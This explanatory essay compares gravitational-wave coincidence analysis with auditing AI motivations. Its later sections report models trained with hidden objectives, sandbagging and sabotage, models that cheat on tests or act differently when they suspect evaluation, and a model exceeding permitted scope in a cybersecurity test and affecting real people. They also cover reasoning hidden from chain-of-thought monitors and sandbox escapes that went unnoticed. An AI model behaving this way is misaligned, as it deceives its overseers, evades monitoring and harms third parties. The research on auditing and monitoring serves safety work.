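These telescopes belonged to different organisations and detected light in different ways, but their teams did not all choose where to look independently. The optical teams searched the area that LIGO and Virgo had given them, and the X-ray and radio teams pointed their telescopes at the optical source. Only Fermi found its signal without help, which is why its burst affects the calculation so much.

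The gamma-ray burst is also strong evidence that nobody faked GW170817, a possibility that took months to investigate for GW150914. To fake the signal by moving the mirrors, a forger would have had to start more than a minute before the gamma rays arrived, and nobody can predict a gamma-ray burst. A forger who altered the files afterwards would have had only a few minutes to do it, and would have had to guess the position and distance of a light source that astronomers had not yet found.

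Physicists could also use the delay to compare the speeds of gravitational waves and light. At the shortest distance that the wave allowed, 26 megaparsecs, the journey took about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ seconds. If both signals had left together, a lead of 1.74 seconds would mean that the wave was faster by about

1.74 / (2.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁶

of the speed of light. If the gamma rays left up to ten seconds later, the wave could instead have been slower by up to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Either way the difference is tiny, which supports the assumption that LIGO's searches make when they allow a wave ten milliseconds to cross between the sites.

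### Fermi's signal after GW150914

*Fermi GBM Observations of LIGO Gravitational Wave Event GW150914* (Connaughton, Burns and colleagues, 2016) reported a weak burst of gamma rays that began 0.4 seconds after LIGO's first detection and lasted about one second. Fermi's monitor had not triggered on the burst, and a routine search for weaker bursts had found nothing that day. The burst appeared only in a more sensitive search that combined data from all 14 of the monitor's detectors and covered the 30 seconds before and after the wave.

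The team fixed the procedure for this search before LIGO began observing. The search also found a burst of lower-energy radiation 11 seconds after the wave, but the team set it aside because it came from near the centre of the galaxy, far from the region where LIGO located the wave's source. The direction of the earlier signal was consistent with GW150914, but Fermi could narrow it down only to about 3,000 square degrees. The source seemed to be almost directly beneath the satellite, where the monitor is least sensitive.

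To estimate how common such signals are, the team ran the same search on about two and a half days of data from around the event. It found 27 signals of this kind, or about one every 2.3 hours. To be cautious, the team used a higher rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per second, or one every 1.7 hours. The false-alarm probability was then

2 × 3 × (1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per s) × 0.4 s × [1 + ln(30/0.256)] = 0.0022.

The factor of 2 allows for a signal before or after the wave, and the factor of 3 for the three energy spectra used in the search. The bracket corrects for the range of time gaps that would have counted, from 0.256 to 30 seconds.

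This formula makes a signal more significant the closer it is to the wave. If the team had treated every moment in the 60 seconds as equally plausible, the probability would have been

1 − exp(−60 × 3 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.028.

The probability of a coincidence is either 1 in 450 or 1 in 36, depending on whether short gaps are given more weight. The team gave them more weight because gamma-ray bursts should follow mergers closely, but that expectation came from neutron stars. Connaughton and colleagues acknowledged that there was no well-established way for two merging black holes to produce detectable light.

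As with the Equinox event, an accident could still have been the more likely explanation. If physicists had thought beforehand that a merger like this had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing gamma rays that Fermi could see, an accident would have been about twice as likely.

### INTEGRAL and the reanalysis

INTEGRAL's shield was working at the time and covered the whole region of sky where LIGO had placed the source. Above 100 keV, its effective area was 30 to 40 times that of Fermi's monitor. Savchenko, Ferrigno and colleagues (2016), in *INTEGRAL upper limits on gamma-ray emission*, found no excess. Using one of the spectra Fermi's team had fitted, they calculated that the shield should have registered the burst at 15 sigma if it came from the southern part of LIGO's region, or 5 sigma if it came from the less likely northern part. They concluded that Fermi's signal was probably a random fluctuation.

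That calculation depends heavily on the spectrum, and the spectrum they used fitted only at a single position, which Fermi's data ruled out. INTEGRAL's shield might have missed a burst with fewer high-energy gamma rays. *INTEGRAL results on the electromagnetic counterparts of gravitational waves* (2018) later acknowledged that the comparison was not straightforward and that the two results could in principle be reconciled.

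Greiner, Burgess and colleagues (2016), in *On the Fermi GBM Event 0.4 sec after GW 150914*, questioned whether there had been a burst. They showed that Fermi's standard software could give misleading results when there were few gamma rays to count. In simulated data with no source, the software still found a source about as bright as the reported signal, while their own method correctly found almost nothing. When they applied their method to the real data, the brightness was consistent with zero, and the spectrum resembled the background just before and after.

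They also checked that their method could detect faint bursts by trying it on GRB 140516A, a real burst that the Swift satellite had detected but Fermi's monitor had not triggered on. The method identified it as a source, although its total count in Fermi's data was even lower than that of the 2015 signal.

Connaughton, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *On the interpretation of the Fermi GBM transient*, replied that the test of whether a source existed had used only two of the 14 detectors. Some of the critics' comparisons assumed a position that held just 2% of LIGO's probability and that Fermi's data excluded. The original team had grouped the data into wider energy bands to reduce the software's bias, and got similar results with a different program. According to the reply, the critics themselves later used all the detectors and recovered a signal of about the original brightness. They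 still considered it a fluctuation because INTEGRAL had not detected it.

The reply is convincing on its main point, that the false-alarm probability doesn't depend on how anyone fits the spectrum. The team calculated this probability by counting how often the same search found similar signals at other times, much as LIGO's analysts count accidental coincidences. So neither the reanalysis nor the reply changes how likely the coincidence is to be an accident, and a false-alarm probability of 0.0022 was never strong evidence for something that theory did not predict.

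The groups also overlapped, though their instruments were separate. Savchenko, who led the INTEGRAL analysis, co-wrote the reanalysis, and von Kienlin co-wrote both the Fermi and INTEGRAL papers. INTEGRAL's measurement is still independent of Fermi's, but because of this overlap, the published opinions about it are not all independent of one another.

### Why physicists accepted only one of them

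| | Burst after GW170817 | Signal after GW150914 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted beforehand? | Yes, within seconds of a neutron-star merger | No established mechanism |
| How Fermi's team found it | Automatic trigger, before LIGO's candidate | Special search around LIGO's detection |
| Strength | Above 5 sigma in each of three detectors | Not significant in any single detector |
| How often Fermi records similar signals | Once in about 8 days | Once in about 1.7 hours |
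| Delay after the wave | 1.74 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| INTEGRAL | Weak signal at the right time | No signal |
| Chance of an accident | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0022 or 0.028 |
| Other light | Visible, infrared, X-ray and radio | None confirmed |

The signal after GW150914 was closer in time to its gravitational wave, but it was much less significant, mainly because similar signals are more than a hundred times as common, even before applying the factor of 3 for the different spectra.

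The teams also counted coincidences differently. For GW170817, they used the observed delay as the width of the window and didn't correct for choosing it after seeing the data. The bracketed factor in the 2015 formula would multiply the timing probability by 5.8, to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Including the position would give 3 × 10⁻⁷, still about 5 sigma. The more lenient method therefore doesn't explain why one claim succeeded and the other didn't.

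In their 2016 paper, Connaughton and colleagues named short gamma-ray bursts and kilonovae as the likely counterparts of mergers involving neutron stars. Astronomers found both the following year. The prediction matters because it limited what could count as a success. For black hole mergers, supporters of a counterpart could have accepted a wide range of delays and spectra, so finding a signal within that range was less impressive.

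### Have black hole mergers produced light since?

The most direct way to test the 2015 signal is to look for another like it. *Searching the Gamma-ray Sky for Counterparts to Gravitational Wave Sources* (2016) reports that Fermi's instruments found nothing for GW151226 or the weak candidate LVT151012. This result was weak evidence against the earlier signal, because Fermi could see only part of the sky region where each source might lie, and any gamma rays might have formed a narrow beam that missed the Earth.

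Veres, Dal Canton and colleagues (2019), in *Fermi GBM follow-up of LIGO-Virgo binary black hole mergers*, simulated how many mergers Fermi would need to observe to find a second burst if the first was real. They expected that finding none in O3 would strongly constrain the proposed explanations.

The searches since then have found no convincing second case:

- *A Joint Fermi-GBM and LIGO/Virgo Analysis of Compact Binary Mergers* (2020) covered the first two runs. It recovered the burst from GW170817 and found no additional coincidence that the teams considered real. One candidate involving a single LIGO detector had a joint false-alarm rate of about one every ten days.
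- *Swift-BAT GUANO follow-up of gravitational-wave triggers in the third LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA observing run* (2024) used another satellite, Swift, to check 636 candidates from O3, 86 of which the final analysis confirmed. It found no significant counterpart.
- *Search for Gravitational Waves Associated with Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting from 86 bursts in the second half of O3. None had a detectable gravitational wave.

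The newest search, by Raj D, examined 161 events from GWTC-5.0 and found no Fermi burst within 1,000 seconds of any of them. This result is expected if the bursts and events are unrelated. The search found 39 pairs within 24 hours of each other, of which about 39 × 2,000/172,800, or 0.45, would fall within 1,000 seconds by chance.

The study also included GW250114, the near-twin of GW150914, and lists no burst within a day of it. This is the closest anyone has come to repeating the 2015 observation, but the study could have missed a similar gamma-ray signal. It started from Fermi's list of weak bursts, and the 2015 signal was too weak for the routine search that existed then.

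Searching for weak signals in gravitational-wave and gamma-ray data at once produces many accidental pairs. *Potential Gravitational-wave and Gamma-ray Multi-messenger Candidate from Oct. 30, 2015* (2019) describes a search for neutron-star mergers too faint to stand out in LIGO's data alone. The search paired possible mergers with gamma-ray bursts that came up to 3.4 seconds later, and one accidental pair was expected in 48 days. Because a pair alone was unremarkable, the search ranked pairs by the strength of the gravitational wave and how closely the two sky positions agreed. It then used time slides of the gamma-ray data to count how often accidental pairs ranked as high as those it had found.

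Astronomers have now detected enough mergers that an impressive-looking coincidence could happen by chance. Fermi's monitor observes about 70% of the sky and operates 85% of the time, so it could have seen the sources of about 230 of the 390 published signals. If its team applied the 2015 search to all 230, they should expect about 230 × 0.0022, or 0.5, accidental signals as significant as the one after GW150914.

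*Constraints on the VHE counterpart of two binary black hole mergers* (2026) describes a short burst in Swift's data that matched GW241125, a merger from November 2024, in time and position but was too weak to trigger the satellite. It also mentions detections by X-ray telescopes on Swift and on the Einstein Probe satellite. Ground-based telescopes then looked for gamma rays of much higher energy and found none, but observing conditions were poor. The merging objects were black holes of about 60 and 47 times the mass of the Sun, so any light would probably have had to come from surrounding gas. The association remains unconfirmed. More instruments support it than supported the 2015 signal, but astronomers have searched many mergers, which makes a chance match more likely.

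### S250818k and the supernova

The most closely watched recent claim involved a much weaker candidate, S250818k, which LIGO and Virgo reported on 18 August 2025. It was a possible merger in which at least one object was lighter than the Sun. According to *Optimizing Kilonova Searches* (2025), the alert went out 16 seconds after the signal and gave a 29% chance of a neutron-star merger and a 71% chance of noise.

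The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, soon found a new source called AT2025ulz in the right part of the sky. It was fading and changing colour quickly, like a kilonova. *AT2025ulz and S250818k* (2025) reports that models of a kilonova and of a young supernova both fitted the first few days of data. If astronomers had stopped observing then, they would have kept AT2025ulz as a strong candidate.

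Further observations pointed to a supernova. Yang and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *AT2025ulz and S250818k*, found with the Hubble Space Telescope that the source was too blue for a kilonova. It had also been about five times as bright in green light as the kilonova of 2017, which was hard to explain with objects of such low mass. Its spectrum showed the broad features of a supernova, and astronomers classified it as type IIb, the explosion of a star that had lost most of its outer hydrogen. The source faded early because the star's outer layers cooled after the shock.

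The search area was so large that a false match was likely from the start. *KilonovaSCORER* (2026) gives the area as 786 square degrees and the distance as 259 ± 62 megaparsecs. The supernova's galaxy is farther away, at roughly 390 megaparsecs. The search area contains nearly five million cubic megaparsecs out to that distance. About one star should explode in that volume every day, at the supernova rate used above for GW170817. Only a minority would be type IIb, but astronomers searching for several days should expect to find some young supernovae.

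A few astronomers have considered whether the supernova and the merger could both be real. In this "superkilonova" scenario, a collapsing star forms small neutron stars, which then merge inside the explosion. *Identification of a Radio Counterpart to SN 2025ulz* (2026) reports faint radio waves compatible with the idea. This is weak evidence, because ordinary type IIb supernovae also produce radio waves when their debris hits gas the star shed earlier. The scenario also makes the claim harder to test, because its supporters can count a supernova as a success even though the search was for a kilonova.

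As of April 2026, the association between S250818k and the supernova depended on whether a fuller analysis of the gravitational-wave data would support it. The collaborations are still examining candidates from that part of the run. If they conclude that S250818k was noise, there will be no merger to confirm, and even if they conclude that it was real, the supernova could be unrelated. GW170817 therefore remains the only gravitational wave with a firmly established counterpart.

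## How could planted traits test the methods used to find AI motivations?

LIGO and Virgo planted false signals partly because they had no confirmed real ones to practise on. Researchers studying what motivates an AI system have a similar problem. They have several methods, but no system whose motivation they already know, so they can't easily tell whether a method works. One solution is to train a known trait into a system and see whether the method detects it.

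### What is a claim about motivation?

Most of this research concerns language models, programs that generate text and can carry out tasks such as writing software. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern in the model's computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. Suppose a model writes code that passes every test. It might be aiming to write working code, to get a high score, or to be released so that it can influence something later. All three aims produce the same behaviour as long as working code scores well and developers release the models with the best scores. They would produce different behaviour if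 the grader began to reward code that users don't want. A claim about motivation is therefore partly a prediction about situations that haven't come up yet. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that models that behave almost identically in training could act very differently once deployed.

The evidence for such a claim is indirect. Researchers can ask the model about its aims, but training shapes its answers too. They can also watch what it does in many situations, or study its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The definition above treats a motivation as a way of predicting behaviour and doesn't assume that any one mechanism inside the model corresponds to it. Researchers can therefore test whether the predictions are right even if nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the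 Beholder* (2025) argues.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The closest thing to a blind injection is an auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden trait into a model and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model and explained how Anthropic's team had made it. The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to keep quiet about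 why. The rebuilt model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing what had been planted in it, and three found the objective. One technique was to look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that people can often interpret.

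Like the Big Dog exercise, this game couldn't test whether the investigators would report something that wasn't there, because the teams weren't also given a model with no planted trait.

### Automated auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Automated auditors, which are language models, can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that one such auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

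*AuditBench* provides many more targets. Its developers planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, producing 56 models. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools.

The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which has a second model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine or alter activations did less well overall. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest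 quarter of the models and 22.2% for the hardest. More thorough training in concealment generally made a model harder to audit.

These rates make the auditor look better than it is. It submits ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeds if any of them is right, whereas LIGO's analysts would have applied a trials factor to correct for the number of guesses. Wrong guesses aren't penalized, and every target has a planted trait, so an auditor that accused every model would lose no marks. On the other hand, a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more.

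### Checking a method against a known answer

Planted traits can also reveal a faulty method before anyone relies on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, wanted to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

Their first method was to train a model on invented documents about the coding style that one party preferred, then see whether the model's own style changed. The party could be the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. They tried this on models they had already trained to please a particular party. The style should have changed most when the documents described that party's preferences, but it changed about as much whichever party they described. The models' written reasoning showed why. For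 example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that because EU law favoured a certain style, the leadership must favour it too.

The team then set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers style A and the users prefer style B, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

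(how often the first copy uses A) − (how often the second copy uses A).

On short programming tasks, this version identified the right party for all three planted models.

The team then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during its training and had no safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to be honest to finish a task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had told it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had told it that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much smaller for an earlier copy, at 40% and 24%. Without the planted models, the team might have trusted its first method and got a meaningless answer about o3.

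### Sealed answers and firm verdicts

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game led by the UK AI Security Institute about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during testing. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three innocent ones with harmless odd habits. As with LIGO's envelope, a blue team had to give its verdict before it learned the answer, in this case by stating how likely each model was to be sandbagging. To win, it had to give both sandbaggers a probability of at least 90% and every innocent model at most 50%, with evidence that a referee could follow. The game had two phases, and the blue team didn't learn its results in between.

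The rules also protected against a mistake in the record of what had been planted, like the one in the Big Dog's envelope. They required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when the red team switched its sandbagging off.

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three innocent models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the team finished with two of the five classified correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

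Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an easier case and got a better result. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two innocent models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, a result that coin tosses would produce one time in 32. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

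The agent's summaries and average scores singled out only one saboteur, because thousands of other conversations obscured the few incriminating ones. The human caught the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A saboteur that recognised the audit as a test might have behaved well in every conversation.

### How many innocent models are enough?

Innocent models show how often an auditing method raises a false alarm, as noise does in LIGO's searches. LIGO's analysts could easily produce examples of noise with time slides, but auditors have to find or build each innocent model separately, because nobody knows how to remove a model's motivation without changing the rest of the model.

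Suppose a method wrongly accuses an innocent model with probability p. The chance that it clears all of n innocent models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a method raises no false alarms on ten models without planted traits, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%, at 95% confidence.

| Innocent models, all cleared | Highest false-alarm rate at 95% confidence |
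|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Treutlein and colleagues had two innocent models, so their result is in the first row. The same formula applies to missed detections, and catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Auditors would need about 15 million innocent models to match the false-alarm probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that LIGO quoted for GW150914.

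A false-alarm rate of 26% would be a serious problem if bad motivations were rare. If 50 of 1,000 models had a bad motivation and a method caught 90% of them, it would correctly flag 45 models and wrongly flag 0.26 × 950 = 247. Only about 15% of the flagged models would have a bad motivation.

The formula also assumes that the innocent models are independent samples of the kind of model auditors will examine later. Ten variants of one original model provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. A control model with nothing planted in it may also have picked up a bad motivation in ordinary training, so auditors can't be sure it is innocent. One of the two innocent models at Anthropic gave a clearly false report when the agent asked it to monitor another system.

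### A register of planted traits

Planted models could cause the same kind of confusion as GW070605, the injection that nobody had recorded. Researchers publish many of them so that others can test their tools, and the planted traits can spread to other models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, published 61 planted models and 96 "students", which picked up the trait by training on text produced by models that had it. To keep auditors from mistaking planted traits for natural ones, a complete register would have to list the planted models, the text they generated, and any models that developers later trained on that text.

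### Does a planted trait resemble a real one?

The people who planted signals at LIGO had a theory of what a real signal looks like, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a motivation acquired in ordinary training looks like inside a model. Collins's objection that a planted signal may not act as a real one would is therefore stronger for traits planted in AI models than it was for Weber's bar detectors.

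There is good evidence that planting a trait leaves traces of its own. Researchers usually plant a trait by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, often on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 33 models. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. Although the text had nothing to do with the planted trait, translating the difference into words produced "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking.

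An automated investigator given this information and allowed five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. The best investigator without the information did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad training, such as the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A tool could therefore do very well on models with planted traits by detecting the fine-tuning, but miss a motivation that developed gradually during ordinary training.

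Minder and colleagues removed most of the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training examples, though this sometimes weakened the trait too. Szablewski and colleagues found this method less reliable when they tested it with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in unrelated data made the trait harder to find in two of their eight comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

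Planting can also make a trait harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. They planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. A tool may therefore fail on a planted model because the planting damaged the model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted model keeps its original knowledge, converses normally, and doesn't differ in obvious ways from the original when the trait isn't relevant.

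Some planted models may not have a stable motivation to find. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 short questions, 20 times each, and counted the incompatible positions they took on each. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, while narrowly fine-tuned models had roughly 1.1 to 2.3 times as many. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was. Another, trained on details from Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked about the model, so it hardly had a consistent character with aims of its own. In a few trials with other models, mixing in harmless data restored normal consistency.

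### Does success on planted traits predict success on real ones?

Szablewski and colleagues doubt that tests on planted traits show how well auditing tools would find natural motivations. They planted three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each trait showed up about equally often under every method. How easily their tools found a trait still varied a great deal, and a method that made one trait easy to find might make another hard. The most realistic method, which blended the examples into a stage of the model's original training, usually produced some of the hardest traits to find. Activation oracles succeeded only 16.3% of the time on the student models, compared with 41.1% on the original planted models. If natural motivations resemble these harder cases, the usual tests make auditing tools look better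 than they are. However, the models were very small, and a preference for Italian food is very different from an intention to deceive.

Tests with planted traits could also underestimate how well the methods work. Taylor and colleagues note that a red team trying to fool auditors may produce models harder to catch than any that arise by accident.

A little direct evidence suggests that success with planted traits carries over to other cases. The Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found behaviour that nobody had planted in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a state the company called "spiritual bliss". Højmark and colleagues applied their corrected measure to a model they had not trained themselves, which had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same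 model without the training in which it learned to cheat. The first example is a visible behaviour and the second is a product of deliberate training, so neither shows that a tool can find a hidden motivation that developed naturally.

Planted traits seem most useful for rejecting methods. If a tool can't find a trait planted in an otherwise normal model, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose traits are unknown. Success is weaker evidence, but it counts for more if the tool also finds traits planted in several different ways and correctly reports no trait in a large number of models that have none. None of the tools in these studies has yet done both. AuditBench's 58% is therefore a success rate on its own models, and nobody knows how to convert it into the chance of finding a trait that wasn't planted.

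## What would count as an independent instrument for AI motivations?

Even AuditBench's best tool missed the planted behaviour in about four runs out of ten. A second tool would help a lot, but only if it missed different models. Researchers who study AI motivations therefore need a second source of evidence with different weaknesses, as LIGO has in Virgo.

### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What researchers examine | How it can mislead them |
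|---|---|---|
| Tests | What the model does in situations they set up | The model may act differently in a test, and tests cover few situations |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes while working on a task | The text may omit the real reasons for an action or give false ones |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes internally | A tool may pick up information that the model doesn't act on |
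| Training history | The data, tasks and grading used in training | Several motivations may fit the same training equally well |
| Records of real use | Logs of what the model did for its users | Bad behaviour may be rare, or may need an opportunity that hasn't come up |

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting, monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, worked substantially better than monitoring its actions and final outputs alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this monitoring can fail. The text may lack the necessary information, it may be too hard to understand, or the monitor (usually another language model) may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. Missing information is the worst of these because a better monitor can't fix it.

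Activations can be misleading even when a tool reads them accurately. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers planted errors in the material that five models were reasoning about. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected the errors almost perfectly but could not predict whether they would reach the model's final answer. Similarly, a probe for deception might detect that a model is processing the idea of deceiving someone even when the model doesn't intend to do it.

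Developers already use training history as evidence about a model's motivations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have given its models hidden and pervasive bad aims. But the training record alone can't show which motivation a model acquired.

### When the model recognises the test

The main difference between this problem and the astronomers' is that a language model may notice that someone is testing it and change what it does, whereas black holes merge the same way whether or not LIGO is switched on. LIGO's blind injections had to fool only the analysts, but a test of an AI system may have to fool the system too.

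Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it is now common. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test for unwanted aims) in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. To look for an effect on the model's choices, Anthropic had an investigator examine activations from its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

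The direction of the effect seems to vary. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task.

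An incident at AISI suggests the opposite. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

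Models that suspect a test therefore sometimes behave better and sometimes worse, so researchers can't correct for this by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, particularly since the model was wrong about the simulation in the original incident. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

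Evaluation awareness can also distort both behavioural tests and written reasoning, as a single disturbance can reach two detectors. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may write reassuring reasoning for the same reason, so agreement between the two adds little evidence about its motivations. In Wang and colleagues' study of planted medical biases, the more often a model mentioned its bias in writing, the more often an auditor without access to its internals found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Behavioural tests and written reasoning may therefore both miss a model that doesn't disclose its reasons.

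### Reasoning that is not written down

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) concluded that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often this happens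 in ordinary use.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

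In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this difficulty as reassuring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that in September, only six months later, the company acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". It proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators so that outsiders can follow the trend.

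Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that got better at predicting text during initial training could also solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it wrote. The team calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction.

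This is a problem for anyone relying on written reasoning, because developers want better text prediction anyway. Training may slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports gains from training models to write more informative reasoning, but nobody yet knows how well those gains last through further training.

### Could activations provide the second channel?

Those who expect activation probes to detect things that text monitors miss can point out that a model has to compute its unwritten reasoning somewhere. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that how much a perfect monitor gains from reading activations as well as text depends on how much relevant information the text leaves out. If models write down less of their reasoning, activations should become more useful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect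 sabotage and deception that the model doesn't mention. In one of its two settings, the probes scored every step, while some text monitors gave no score for some steps because the monitoring model refused or its provider blocked the request.

Others doubt that activations will be enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They point out that some interpretability methods would fail if dangerous behaviour had no stable internal pattern. They also cite the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees the field as one layer of protection among several. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes were about as accurate as medium-sized text monitors and used far less compute, but left open whether some dangerous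 states show up only in activations.

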